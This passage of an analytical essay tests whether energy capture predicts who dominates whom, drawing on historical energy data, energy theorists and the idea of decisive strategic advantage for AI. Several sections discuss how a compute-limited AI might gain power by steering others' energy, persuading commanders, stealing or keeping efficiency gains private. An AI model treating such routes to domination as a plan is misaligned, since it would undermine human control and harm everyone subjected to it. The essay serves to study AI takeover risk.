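# Does control of energy predict decisive strategic advantage? The historical record and AI

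## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People need energy to eat, heat their homes, smelt iron, move goods and fight, so a shortage of it limits what they can do. A bolder claim, with a long history in anthropology and the study of international politics, is that the energy an actor captures also limits how much power it can hold over others. If so, comparing energy supplies should predict who dominates whom. The claim matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems run on electricity, and some researchers expect the leader in AI to gain a commanding position over everyone else.

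In 1840 China used energy equal to about 121 million tonnes of oil, most of it as food, firewood and animal fodder. Britain used about 33 million, according to *World Energy Consumption* by the economic historian Paolo Malanima (2022). Two years later, China lost the First Opium War to Britain despite having had more than three and a half times its energy supply. The Chinese figure is rough, since Malanima multiplies an Asia-wide average for food, wood and fodder by China's population, but the gap is wide. Even adding all the energy used in India, much of which the East India Company then ruled, brings Britain's total to only about 99 million tonnes. Britain did use more energy per person than China, because it had far fewer people.

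### Energy, power and efficiency

*Energy capture* means all the energy a society takes in and uses, including food, animal power, fuels and electricity. Researchers give it as a total or per person. In *Social Development* (2010), the historian Ian Morris estimates it at 4,000 to 5,000 kilocalories per person per day in the simplest tropical hunter-gatherer societies and 230,000 in the United States in 2000. Malanima estimates that the world average in 2016 was about 57,000. The two historians count different things. Morris also includes raw materials, such as those in buildings and clothes. Malanima leaves out the energy that weapons release and, for economies before electricity, the wind and water that drove ships and mills.

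Malanima's tables measure *primary energy*, which is energy as people find it in nature, before they convert it into electricity, motion or heat. He counts charcoal as the firewood used to make it, and electricity from a coal plant as the coal burned to generate it. A kilogram of oil holds about 10,000 kilocalories, roughly what an adult eats in four or five days.

In physics, *power* is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule of energy per second. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses just under 100 watts. By Morris's figures, the average American in 2000 used about 11,000 watts. For whole countries, the usual unit of energy is the terawatt-hour, which is a trillion watts for one hour. A large one-gigawatt power station running continuously would produce nearly nine terawatt-hours in a year, and China's energy supply in 1840 comes to about 1,400 terawatt-hours.

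In war, the rate at which energy is released matters as well as the amount. A kilogram of gunpowder holds roughly three megajoules, about a third of an adult's daily food, and releases it in a fraction of a second. Malanima similarly notes that sails and watermills delivered impressive power in the old economies while supplying less than 1 percent of the energy. A yearly energy total can therefore miss the flows that decided a battle.

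*Conversion efficiency* is how much useful result an actor gets from each unit of energy. By Morris's rule of thumb, it takes about ten calories of feed to grow one calorie of meat, an efficiency of 10 percent. A Hoover Institution essay drawn from Morris's later work lists the amount of energy, the efficiency of its use and the variety of its uses as separate sources of prosperity. The same distinction applies to armies, since two states with equal fuel can get very different fighting forces out of it.

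### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined *decisive strategic advantage*, the most demanding term for superiority over rivals. An actor has this advantage when its lead in technology and other assets is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition that opens Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Having the advantage is different from using it. Bostrom uses *singleton* for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, separates the question of whether an AI project would gain the advantage from the question of whether it would then form a singleton.

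Winning a war, leading the world economy and being the strongest state all fall well short of this. Britain defeated China in 1842 and forced a treaty on it, but did not come to rule the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, more than any other country, but Forethought points out that the countries producing the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls the United States by far the most powerful state on the planet but says it is not a global hegemon.

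Destroying a rival is also easier than dominating it, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. A country with nuclear missiles can wreck a rival that it could never govern. The same entry adds that the advantage depends on the era. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

### Power as resources and power as outcomes

Testing whether energy predicts power over others requires a way to measure that power, and scholars have two. One is to add up an actor's resources, such as people, steel, soldiers, money and fuel. The other is to look at outcomes, meaning how often the actor gets others to do what they otherwise would not have done.

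The two measures can diverge for a long time. The Carnegie Endowment's introduction to its series on American power (2026) describes a country with extraordinary resources "across every dimension of national power" that has nonetheless struggled to achieve many of its foreign policy aims. Such gaps arise partly because a state cannot use most of its resources against its rivals. In the Asia of 1840, coal made up about 1 percent of the energy in Malanima's tables. Nearly all the rest went into food, fires and working animals, and an emperor could not divert the food his subjects lived on to a war. Political scientists use the term *net resources* for what a state has left for use against rivals after the costs of production, welfare and internal security.

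Resources are easier to count, but a resource index may already include energy. Energy consumption is one of the six components of the widely used Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), so a correlation between energy and CINC scores is partly a correlation of energy with itself.

Judging usable energy by outcomes alone makes the argument even more circular. A defender of the energy theory could answer the case of China by saying that only the energy each side could use on the Chinese coast mattered, and that Britain had more of it there. This may well be true. But if the only evidence for it is that Britain won, then no war could ever count against the theory, since the winner had more usable energy by definition. The reply becomes an explanation once someone measures usable energy without looking at the result, for instance from the coal, powder and rations that each fleet and garrison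 had in store.

### Three versions of the claim

People who link energy to power often slide between three different claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The *ceiling claim* is that an actor cannot do more than its available energy allows. In its strictest form, this follows from the conservation of energy, so no historical event could refute it. It can be tested once someone quantifies the ceiling, for example by estimating the least energy that a given conquest requires. A conqueror who succeeded with less would refute this version of the claim. The estimate must also specify whose energy counts. An army that eats captured grain and rides captured horses uses energy it did not bring, so a ceiling calculated from its home supply will be too low.

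The *ranking claim* is that the rival with more energy usually prevails. China's defeat does not refute it, because "usually" allows for exceptions. A large set of contests, chosen without regard to who won, would refute it if the side with more energy did no better than a coin toss, or if energy added nothing to a prediction already based on other facts. The measure of energy has to be chosen before the test, since different measures can give different answers. China was far ahead of Britain in total energy in 1840, but Britain was ahead in national energy per person. If one compares only the richest regions, as Morris does for 1800, the two are almost level, with 38,000 kilocalories per person per day in Britain and 36,000 in the Yangzi delta.

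The *sufficiency claim* is that a large enough energy lead is enough for decisive strategic advantage. It cannot be tested without a threshold, such as ten times the energy of the nearest rival or more than half of the world's supply, because a defender could explain any failure by saying that the lead was too small. An actor that passed the threshold, tried to dominate and failed would refute that version of the claim. A case in which the actor never tried would not settle it, and historical cases can be hard to classify because restraint and inability can look the same from outside.

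Even if energy sets a ceiling on a state's military effort, the state with the higher ceiling may not be the stronger one. Suppose state A captures 100 units of energy a year and state B captures 40, and even the best methods turn no more than half of a state's energy into military effort. A's ceiling is then 50 and B's is 20. If A converts 5 percent of its energy and B converts 20 percent, A gets 5 units of effort and B gets 8. Both states are far below their ceilings, as the claim allows, but B is stronger.

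In general, if *E* is energy and *e* is the efficiency with which an actor turns it into effort against its rival, that effort is *E* × *e*, and B comes out ahead whenever

*e*(B) / *e*(A) > *E*(A) / *E*(B).

Here the right-hand side is 2.5 and B's efficiency is four times A's. Energy alone reliably ranks rivals only if they are about equally efficient, or if the energy gap is larger than any likely efficiency gap. On Malanima's totals for 1840, Britain needed to be at least 3.6 times as efficient as China at turning its national energy supply into force where the two met. The sufficiency claim depends on the same inequality. Anyone who holds that a tenfold energy lead guarantees domination is assuming that no rival will become ten times as efficient, an assumption that advanced AI puts in doubt.

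### Compute and the compute-limited AI

For AI, the resource closest to energy is *compute*, the computing operations available to train and run AI systems. Compute requires both chips and electricity. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to seven megawatts, not counting cooling. An owner who has only enough electricity to run those chips would need more of both to get more compute. Whichever is in shorter supply limits the compute an owner can use.

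A country rich in electricity leads in compute only if it can also get chips, and no country makes advanced chips alone. Forethought notes that the essential steps in making them are spread across the globe, and that if the United States cut itself off, it would have to repeat the progress of ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the patterns on the most advanced chips.

A *compute-limited AI* is an AI system, or the owner of one, with a small share of the world's compute. Its prospects depend heavily on *leverage*, meaning the resources an actor brings under its direction relative to the energy or compute it uses. For example, someone who persuades a general to move a division uses a few kilocalories in the conversation and sets thousands of soldiers and vehicles in motion.

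In a guest passage in Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought unlikely. He added in the comments that even this increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. A reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce everyone, because it could target a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces, or steal. Christiano answered that theft would help only a team that was better at it than everyone else, and that governments seemed more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let the firm plunder theirs. His 10,000-fold figure concerns what a small actor would have to produce, and is a much weaker guide to what it could seize or persuade others to do. Christiano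 also conceded that a rapid and unexpected jump in capability could change his conclusion.

### The missing case

No state has ever dominated the whole world. Mearsheimer, in The National Interest, thinks none can, because armies are hard to send and supply across oceans against another great power, and because nationalism makes a hostile country extremely difficult to occupy. He thinks a great power can at most hope to dominate its own region. By his count, only the United States has done so in modern times. Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tried and failed.

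History can therefore test the sufficiency claim only on smaller gains, such as victory in a war, control of a region, or a few decades of economic leadership. Grace suggests this approach when she asks who has gained a decisive strategic advantage on a scale smaller than the world. Generalizing from these cases to the whole world is risky, though. An actor with 30 percent of the world's energy may have more than any single rival but still face a coalition with 70 percent. So even if the side with more energy won every two-sided war, that would not show that the largest power could defeat all the others at once. History could also understate what an AI project could achieve. Human conquerors depend on officers and governors who may desert them, but an AI might overcome this obstacle even though it stopped five great powers. Grace's summary of Bostrom lists AI solutions to the problem of loyalty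 among the factors that could widen a leading project's advantage.

There is no direct case to examine, so the claim has to be tested with several kinds of indirect evidence. Anthropologists, ecologists and political scientists have proposed reasons why energy should limit power. Economic historians have reconstructed energy use over centuries, which can be compared with the list of leading states. Political scientists have coded the wars and disputes since 1816 in enough detail to test the ranking claim statistically. Individual cases, such as World War II and the conquests by small forces, show how an energy lead helped or failed to help. Figures on electricity and chips in the United States and China help show who could hold such a lead now, and growth models help assess whether a lead in AI could become an energy lead. For the compute-limited AI, the most direct evidence comes from recent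 experiments and incidents in which AI systems achieved a lot, or very little, using a small amount of energy.

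## Theories of energy as the limit on power

### Lotka on natural selection

The argument that energy decides contests began in biology. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka drew on the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things compete above all for available energy. Energy is *available* if it can do work. The chemical energy in a sack of grain is available, while most of the heat in a lukewarm pond is not. Lotka meant available energy throughout, and *What did Lotka really say?*, a later reassessment of his papers, calls this point essential.

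Lotka assumed that organisms need available energy to survive and reproduce, and that a species better at capturing energy and using it to preserve itself will grow at the expense of others. If some energy is still untapped, a species that can capture it also increases the total flow of energy through living things. Lotka's example was American farmland, which then fed about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, the same standing crop would support twice as many people, and twice as much energy would flow through people and their food each year. He concluded that natural selection tends to make the total flow of energy through living things as large as the constraints allow.

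Lotka's principle is the closest thing in biology to a basis for the ranking claim, but he attached conditions to it. When the energy supply is fixed, he thought the advantage went to the organism that used its share most economically. When the supply can grow, he expected that equally efficient groups would sooner or later compete, and that the one better at tapping new sources would win. He also admitted that he had not established what "compatible with the constraints" means, and almost any outcome fits the principle until someone specifies the constraints in advance.

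Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, an introduction to Lotka's paper, that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. This claim is too strong, because organisms need energy but no physical law guarantees that those with more of it will leave more descendants. Van Valen's *Energy and Evolution* proposed a narrower principle, that selection maximizes only the energy that goes into growth and reproduction. That energy resembles a state's net resources more than its total energy capture.

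Applying the theory to states requires further argument, because natural selection works on large populations over many generations. There have been only a handful of great powers at any one time, and a defeated state can survive and copy the winner's methods.

### White and Cottrell on human societies

The anthropologist Leslie White gave efficiency an explicit place in the theory. In a 1943 article that Garcia (2023), in *¿Por qué recordar la sociología de Fred Cottrell?*, quotes, White held that culture develops when people use more energy per head each year, when their tools put that energy to work more efficiently, or both. The usual shorthand is

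*C* = *E* × *T*,

where *C* is the level of cultural development, *E* is energy per head per year and *T* is the efficiency of the tools.

Suppose country A has 100 units of energy per head and an efficiency of 1, so that *C* is 100. Country B has 50 units per head but is three times as efficient, so its *C* is 150. So under White's formula, a country that uses less energy per head can still rank higher. But the formula measures development per person, and a war also depends on population. If A has four times as many people as B, A's national total is higher, at 400 for every 150 of B's.

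White still put energy first. In a 1949 passage quoted in Robert Freitas's *Xenology*, he called energy "primary and basic" and tools merely the means that serve it. He reasoned that the energy supply can grow indefinitely, while a tool's efficiency can improve only within limits.

For engines and furnaces, the record supports him. Smil (2004), in *World History and Energy*, estimates that the commercial energy supply per person rose from 14 gigajoules in 1900 to about 60 in 2000, while the world's population grew from 1.6 to 6.1 billion, so the total supply grew about sixteenfold. Smil also estimates that the useful energy left after conversion losses grew at least 25-fold, so better efficiency contributed a factor of only about 1.5. The best thermal power stations passed 40 percent efficiency by 2003, and because efficiency cannot exceed 100 percent, they can improve by at most another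 factor of 2.5.

The sociologist Fred Cottrell made a more cautious argument in *Energy and Society* (1955). He wrote that the energy available to man "limits what he can do and influences what ..." (quoted in *Culture and Energy Usage*). His central concept was *surplus energy*, the energy people have left after subtracting what they spent to obtain it. More surplus allows a greater variety of activities. Garcia links the idea to the modern *energy return on investment*, the energy obtained divided by the energy spent obtaining it.

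The distinction can change a ranking, because a country that captures less energy than another can have more left after extraction. A country that gets 100 units of energy from poor oil fields, at a return of 2 to 1, must use 50 of them on extraction and has 50 left. A country that gets 60 units from rich coal seams, at 20 to 1, uses 3 and has 57 left.

The supply of wood limited Britain's iron production until coke, made from coal, replaced charcoal. According to Smil, British furnaces and forges in the 1720s made nearly 20,000 tons of pig iron a year with charcoal from at least 1,100 square kilometres of managed woodland. At that rate, a million tons would have needed about 55,000 square kilometres, roughly a quarter of Great Britain. Coke allowed Britain to smelt more than a million tons a year from the mid-1830s.

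Cottrell's theory supports little beyond the ceiling claim. He insisted that the outcome also depends on the values of those who control the energy, and that nothing in high-energy technology guarantees that everyone will adopt it. Garcia, who admires the book, finds the second half of its thesis weak because "influences" can refer to an effect too vague to detect. Cottrell did describe one effect that bears directly on power. He argued that machines that use a lot of energy lead to large production units, which require concentrated command. A few people then direct a great deal of energy, which makes their positions worth capturing.

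### Kardashev's scale

The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by energy in 1964. He wanted to know how strong a radio signal from another civilization would have to be for astronomers to detect it with ordinary equipment. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) reproduces his three types. A Type I civilization uses about 4 × 10^12 watts, close to what humanity used at the time. Type II harnesses the output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts. Kardashev concluded that Type II and III civilizations could broadcast to the universe, while those at humanity's level could only listen.

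His argument therefore supports a ceiling on one activity, broadcasting, and contains no contest between civilizations. Nielsen traces the popular reading of Type I, as mastery of a whole planet, to later writers such as the physicist Michio Kaku. The astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a finer scale, which others turned into the formula

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10,

where *P* is power in watts. Humanity's 1.7 × 10^13 watts in 2015 gives 0.72. Doubling a civilization's energy adds only 0.03, so the scale can barely separate rivals on the same planet.

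The gaps between Kardashev's types of civilization help the sufficiency claim. A Type II civilization has a hundred trillion times the energy of a Type I civilization, and it is hard to imagine any efficiency that would make up for that. But no state has ever had a lead anywhere near that large. Even in Kardashev's own field, aiming a signal can replace a great deal of energy. A signal sent in all directions needs about 10^15 watts for a 100-metre antenna to pick it up 1,000 light years away. With 300-metre antennas at both ends, pointed at each other, about 10^7 watts is enough. Most of that hundred-million-fold saving comes from aiming the beam, and a small part comes from the larger receiver.

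### The least energy a computation needs

White was right that efficiency has limits, but in computing the limit is extremely far away. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must spend to erase one *bit*, the smallest unit of information. Before the erasure, the memory may be in either of two states. Afterwards it is in one particular state, whatever it held before. Halving the number of possible states lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of disorder, by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Since total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings must gain at least as much in the form of heat. At temperature *T*, that heat is at least

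*kT* ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One watt could power about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers while drawing 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules. Each operation erases many bits. If one assumes 1,000, Landauer's minimum for the operation is 2.9 × 10^-18 joules, and the chip uses about 240,000 times as much. Newer chips are more efficient, but they still use far more than the minimum.

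Conventional chips are unlikely to reach Landauer's limit, because they have to charge wires and keep their signals well above thermal noise. But the limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that kept its intermediate results and then ran its steps backwards could in principle use even less energy.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so one H100 draws as much power as 35 brains. Nobody knows how many operations a second a computer would need to match a brain. If it needs 10^15, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the H100. If it needs 10^17, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient, and if it needs only 10^13, the H100 is already about three times as efficient as the brain. Whatever the number, 20 watts is enough to plan a military campaign or run a ministry, because human brains do both. A megawatt runs about 1,400 H100s, but it could run 50,000 devices that each drew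 as little power as a brain.

So the ceiling claim is true but of little use for estimating how much thinking a compute-limited AI could do. Better hardware and software could in principle overcome a rival's lead of ten or even a thousand times the electricity. But these improvements would have to stay private, because a rival that got the same methods would become equally efficient and regain its full lead.

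### Why steering costs less than the energy steered

Physical work offers no comparable energy savings. Lifting a tonne by 100 metres takes about one megajoule, however well the machine is designed. An AI with little energy would therefore have to move armies or build factories mostly with energy that others had captured, and its prospects would depend on how easily it could direct those others.

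Directing a large flow of energy can take very little energy. For example, a pipe that carries 100 litres of water a second down a 100-metre drop to a turbine delivers about 98 kilowatts, or 350 megajoules in an hour. An operator can start the flow by giving a stiff valve a quarter turn. Against a resistance of 50 newton-metres, this takes about 80 joules, so the first hour's flow carries more than four million times the energy used to release it. The water already had its energy because of its height, and the operator only removed an obstacle. The work needed to open the valve depends mainly on friction, while the energy released also depends on how long the water runs. A light switch works on the same principle, as does a transistor, in which a small voltage controls a larger current.

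The same applies to a chain of command. Suppose a general gives an order to five officers, each of whom passes it to five more people, and so on until it reaches 15,625 soldiers at the sixth step. The general and the officers in between number 3,906. If each spends ten minutes passing on the order, at a whole-body power of 100 watts, each uses about 14 kilocalories, and together they use about 56,000. The soldiers eat about 55 million kilocalories a day, at 3,500 each, so passing on the order takes about a thousandth as much energy as their daily food contains. Counting fuel for their vehicles would make that fraction smaller.

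The main theoretical reason to doubt the ranking claim is that it assumes an actor commands the energy it captures. If directing energy takes little energy, one actor's supply can end up serving another. Some energy theorists came close to saying this themselves. The anthropologist Richard Adams, who saw himself as White's intellectual descendant, argued that social power comes from control over energy processes, according to the publisher's summary of *Energy and Structure* (1975). His later book, *The Eighth Day* (1988), treats "trigger processes" as basic to social evolution. *Culture and Energy Usage* explains that for the ecologist Howard Odum, the gross amount of energy was only a starting point, and what mattered was the feedback that channels it into useful work.

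That encyclopedia article uses the stirrup as its example. Europeans had ridden horses for centuries, and the stirrup gave them no additional energy, but it let them put more force behind the tip of a lance and stay in the saddle when they struck. The article follows the historian Lynn White in tracing feudalism to this change. Other historians have disputed that much bigger claim, but the mechanical point does not depend on it.

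A little energy can steer a lot only under certain conditions, though. Someone had to build the dam and the pipe before a quarter turn could release any water, and the general's order works only because a state has spent years recruiting, feeding and disciplining the soldiers. People can also refuse orders. Owners of large energy supplies know their controls are valuable and guard them, and they can use the same methods themselves. A small actor gains on a larger one only if it is better at steering, or if the larger actor's controls are easier to reach. The physics shows that this is possible but not how often it happens.

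### Critics and replies

Smil, whose figures support White's case, rejects the idea that energy explains which societies succeed. He accepts that energy sets a ceiling on a society's power, and he thinks the economic leadership of the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States had its material origins in peat, coal and oil. But he points out that the Soviet Union was the world's largest producer of oil and gas before it collapsed, and that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan prospered with almost no domestic energy resources. No loss of energy supplies can explain the decline of the Western Roman Empire, and the Mongols conquered much of Asia without new sources of power or better use of existing fuel.

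Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. Japan has little oil of its own but imports a lot, and by Smil's own figures the average Japanese used about 170 gigajoules in 2000, nearly three times the world average. Japan's success is therefore evidence against the importance of owning energy resources, but hardly against the importance of energy capture. The Soviet Union lost the Cold War to a rival that used even more energy, as the ranking claim predicts. The Mongols are a better counterexample, because a small population of herders overran much larger farming societies.

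The political economists Shimshon Bichler and Jonathan Nitzan view power differently. In *Growing Through Sabotage* (2020), they argue that the powerful must constantly restrict what others can do. They call this *strategic sabotage*, a term from the economist Thorstein Veblen. Too little sabotage leaves resistance intact, while too much provokes revolt or ruins the society the rulers want to control. In business, they argue, owners try to beat the average return and can do so by holding others back.

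This means a state can overtake a rival without capturing any more energy. A state with 40 units of energy that faces a rival with 100 could try to grow its supply to two and a half times its current size. It could also blockade the rival's ports or wreck its refineries until the rival has less than 40 units left, perhaps at a small fraction of the cost. Anyone who had predicted the winner by comparing energy supplies before the conflict would then have been wrong.

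Bichler and Nitzan write mostly about hierarchy within capitalist societies, and they count so much as sabotage, from unemployment to advertising and junk food, that the total energy it uses would be very hard to measure. Their theory also gives some support to the view that energy limits power, because they hold that sabotage absorbs a significant share of the energy a society captures. If so, keeping people obedient takes a lot of energy even when giving them an order takes little, and whoever seizes a hierarchy has to keep supplying that energy. They also think that people seek hierarchical power for its own sake and that energy capture grows partly as a result, so if strong states turn out to use more energy, their power may have come first.

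One of energy theorists' two main replies to such critics is to claim less. Charles Hall, Cutler Cleveland and Robert Kaufmann wrote in 1986, in a passage Garcia quotes, that human factors leave a wide range of possibilities within the limits set by net energy but cannot remove those limits. Adams similarly treated only global processes as determined and allowed for much more uncertainty in local events. Theorists who reply this way can still claim that energy sets a ceiling on power, but they largely give up on predicting which of two particular rivals will win.

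The other reply, which follows from Lotka's expectation of equally efficient rivals, does defend the ranking claim. Methods spread, so an advantage in efficiency may disappear while an advantage in coal or oil remains. This defense is weaker for short contests, because methods take time to spread. By Smil's account, the Chinese cast their first guns before the end of the thirteenth century and the Europeans were only a few decades behind, which is quick for a civilization but much longer than most wars last.

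## Long-run records of energy use and leading states

If efficiency evens out as methods spread, the ranking claim should hold best over centuries. The longest record for testing this is Morris's index of social development, which runs from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. Morris built it to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world, after deciding that historians disagreed partly because they defined their terms differently and used different evidence.

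### How Morris scores societies

Morris defines social development as a society's ability to get things done, which includes feeding its people and extending its power over other communities. He compares the West, by which he means the societies that grew out of the first farming villages of south-west Asia, with the East, the societies that grew out of the first farming villages between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers. At each date he scores only the most developed part of each region, its core. The Western core was in Italy at the height of the Roman Empire, in north-western Europe in 1800 and in the United States in 2000. The Eastern core was in China for almost the whole period, but the Eastern energy figures for 1900 and 2000 are Japan's.

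Each core gets points for four traits: energy capture per person, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. The highest value anywhere in 2000 earns 250 points, and other societies earn points in proportion:

points = 250 × (the society's value) / (the highest value in 2000).

Morris (2013) explains his scoring in *The Measure of Civilization*, a public talk. For energy, the highest value is the American 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, and one point stands for 920 kilocalories. Organisation is harder to measure, so Morris uses the population of the largest city as a proxy. Tokyo had 26.7 million residents in 2000, and a city earns one point for every 106,800 people. For information technology, he combines literacy and numeracy rates with a multiplier for the available equipment.

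Of his measures, war-making capacity depends most on his own judgement. He considers the number of fighters, the range and force of their weapons, and how fast an army can move and supply itself, then estimates how many times greater capacity was in one period than in another. He puts Western forces in 2000 at 50 times the capacity of those in 1900, but calls this a guesstimate and thinks 100 times would be just as plausible.

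| Core and date | Energy (kcal per person per day) | Energy points | Organisation | War-making | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1 CE | 31,000 | 33.8 | 9.4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.3 |
| Song China, 1100 | 30,000 | 32.7 | 9.4 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 42.2 |
| West, 1800 | 38,000 | 41.4 | 8.4 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.6 |
| East, 1800 | 36,000 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 49.8 |
| West, 2000 | 230,000 | 250.0 | 156.4 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.4 |
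| East, 2000 | 104,000 | 113.3 | 250.0 | 12.50 | 189.00 | 564.8 |

On the full index, the West led from soon after the last Ice Age until 541 CE, the East led until 1773, and the West has led since. The dates are almost the same on energy alone, with the East ahead from about 550 to 1750.

The record supports a version of the ceiling claim. Energy use in Roman Italy and Song China, a thousand years apart, levelled off at around 30,000 kilocalories per person per day, and the largest city in each had about a million people. No city grew much beyond that before people began burning fossil fuels on a large scale. Morris suggests that none could have, and proposes checking this against other parts of the world.

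### How much of the index is energy

Energy accounts for 77 to 82 percent of the total in the table's four rows before 2000, but only 28 percent of the Western total and 20 percent of the Eastern total in 2000. The difference comes from the scoring. An army can have less than a thousandth of a modern army's destructive power, but nobody can live on a thousandth of the energy a modern American uses. Ice Age foragers therefore score 4.4 points for energy, while Rome's legions score 0.12 for war-making.

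The historian Kenneth Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, points out the odd result that the 6 percent energy gap between West and East in 1800 is worth more than four times as many points on Morris's index as all the West's gains in war-making between 3000 BCE and Napoleon. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, objects that the four traits do not have the equal weight Morris intended.

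Morris conceded in his talk that equal weights "may be wrong" but saw no better option. He also recalculated the index with logarithms of the scores, which reduces the influence of energy, and Currie reports that the pattern stayed basically the same. Morris considered keeping only energy, since the other traits are ways of using it. He decided against this because energy alone misses most of what happened in the twentieth century. Between 1900 and 2000, energy capture per person in the Western core rose two and a half times, while by his estimates war-making capacity rose 50-fold and information technology about 80-fold. Even if those two estimates are several times too high, conversion efficiency and new inventions must account for much of the growth in military power. Like Leslie White's formula, the index starts from energy per head, but it has no separate term for efficiency.

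Energy's large share of the totals matters less in comparing East with West, because the comparison depends on the gap between their scores. In 1100 the East was 11.4 points ahead, and more of that lead came from city size (7.0 points) than from energy (4.4). The largest Eastern city had about a million people, and the largest Western one about 250,000. Currie, who considers city populations the best measured of the four traits, finds much the same sequence of leads using city populations alone.

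### Can the estimates rank two societies?

The Roman figure shows how uncertain the older estimates are. Economic historians who start from the empire's total output estimate the equivalent of 4,400 to 7,600 kilocalories per person per day, or up to 12,700 for Italy alone. Wages recorded in Rome and Pompeii would have bought about 25,000 kilocalories of wheat a day on average, but individual wages range from 12,000 to more than 43,000. Morris chose 31,000. He argues that the output estimates leave out most of the firewood, building materials and other goods that people used, and he points to the size of Roman houses, the number of shipwrecks and the lead pollution from metalworking.

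He admits that his scores contain mistakes but thinks they are probably off by less than 10 percent. He accepts that errors of 20 percent would refute his argument. If he has scored the West 10 percent too low and the East 10 percent too high, the East still leads on the full index for seven centuries.

On energy alone, the East is never more than 16 percent ahead of the West, so the same correction removes its lead at every date. Rome was only 15 percent ahead of Han China, so errors of 10 percent in the other direction would put China ahead. Morris's energy estimates from 500 BCE to 1800 CE are therefore too rough to show which core captured more energy per person.

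Even an accurate ranking by energy use might not show which societies can do more. Pomeranz notes that Canadians use twice as much energy per person as the Japanese, and that North Korea uses almost twice as much as the Philippines. Climate, efficiency and the mix of goods can account for gaps of that size. He accepts that the 43-fold gap between the United States and Bangladesh reflects a real difference in what the two societies can do.

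The index is also partly circular. Morris wants his traits to be independent, yet he describes both city size and war-making as functions of energy capture, which is reasonable as a theory about causes. He finds, for example, that cities of 100,000 people appear once a society captures a little over 20,000 kilocalories per person, and cities of half a million or more at about 27,000. This correlation is good evidence only if he measured energy and city size separately. He mostly did, since he takes city sizes from written records and excavated areas. But he argues that ancient Greece had high energy capture partly because so many Greeks lived in towns, so his estimate of Greek energy is partly a measure of Greek organisation.

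A different problem with the war-making scores is that some of them already include a judgment about who was stronger. Currie observes that Morris sets these scores by comparing East directly with West, as when he rates the armies of Ming China below those of the Habsburgs and Ottomans.

### New fuels and leading economies

The political scientist William Thompson compares single states instead of whole regions, and he focuses more on which energy source a state uses than on how much energy it captures. In his theory, growth comes in bursts, when a cluster of inventions creates new industries. One country at a time, the *lead economy*, pioneers these industries. It earns monopoly profits until others catch up, and it spends some of the money on a navy with global reach. Thompson calls a country in this position the *system leader*. In *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*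 (2012), he adds that a cluster of inventions has much larger effects when it comes with a new fuel and a new engine to burn it.

Thompson later developed the argument with Leila Zakhirova in *Racing to the Top* (2019), whose main cases are China, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. They call the Chinese transition to new energy incomplete and the Dutch one partial.

By 1050, coal in Song China was 30 to 50 percent cheaper than wood for household cooking and heating, and by 1075 Kaifeng, the capital, had markets that sold only coal. Chinese ironmasters learned to smelt with coke about six centuries before the British did. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that China produced 75,000 to 150,000 tons of taxed iron in 1078, about two and a half times the output of England and Wales in 1640. Another specialist suspected that Hartwell was wrong by a factor of ten, but according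 to later work cited by Morris, Hartwell's numbers are roughly right.

But the Chinese used coal only for heat. Muscles, wind and water still did all the mechanical work, so cheap coal could not drive a pump or a loom. The Song were also vulnerable to invasion. Invaders from the north took Kaifeng in 1127, and the Mongols later conquered the rest of the country, which Thompson says they did partly with the Song's own inventions.

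The Dutch Republic burned peat in its breweries and brickworks and used windmills to saw timber and drain land. Peat holds only 5 to 10 megajoules per kilogram, against 25 or more for good coal, according to figures Morris takes from Smil. The Dutch had no engine to turn its heat into motion, and their windmills could produce only as much motion as the wind allowed. At sea, as Thompson notes, wind power was nothing new, and the Dutch advances lay in shipbuilding and routes. The republic got a lot out of two old energy sources but never moved to one that could keep growing.

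Britain used the steam engine to turn heat into motion. Early engines pumped water out of coal mines, so burning some coal made it possible to dig more. In Thompson's figures, British energy consumption per person roughly doubled between 1700 and 1800 and then rose almost sixfold by 1900. Morris gives much slower growth for the Western core as a whole, at 19 percent in the eighteenth century and 142 percent in the nineteenth. The main reason is probably that Morris also counts food, wood and raw materials. The fossil fuel in his estimate also rises almost sixfold between 1800 and 1900, from 7,000 to 41,000 kilocalories per person.

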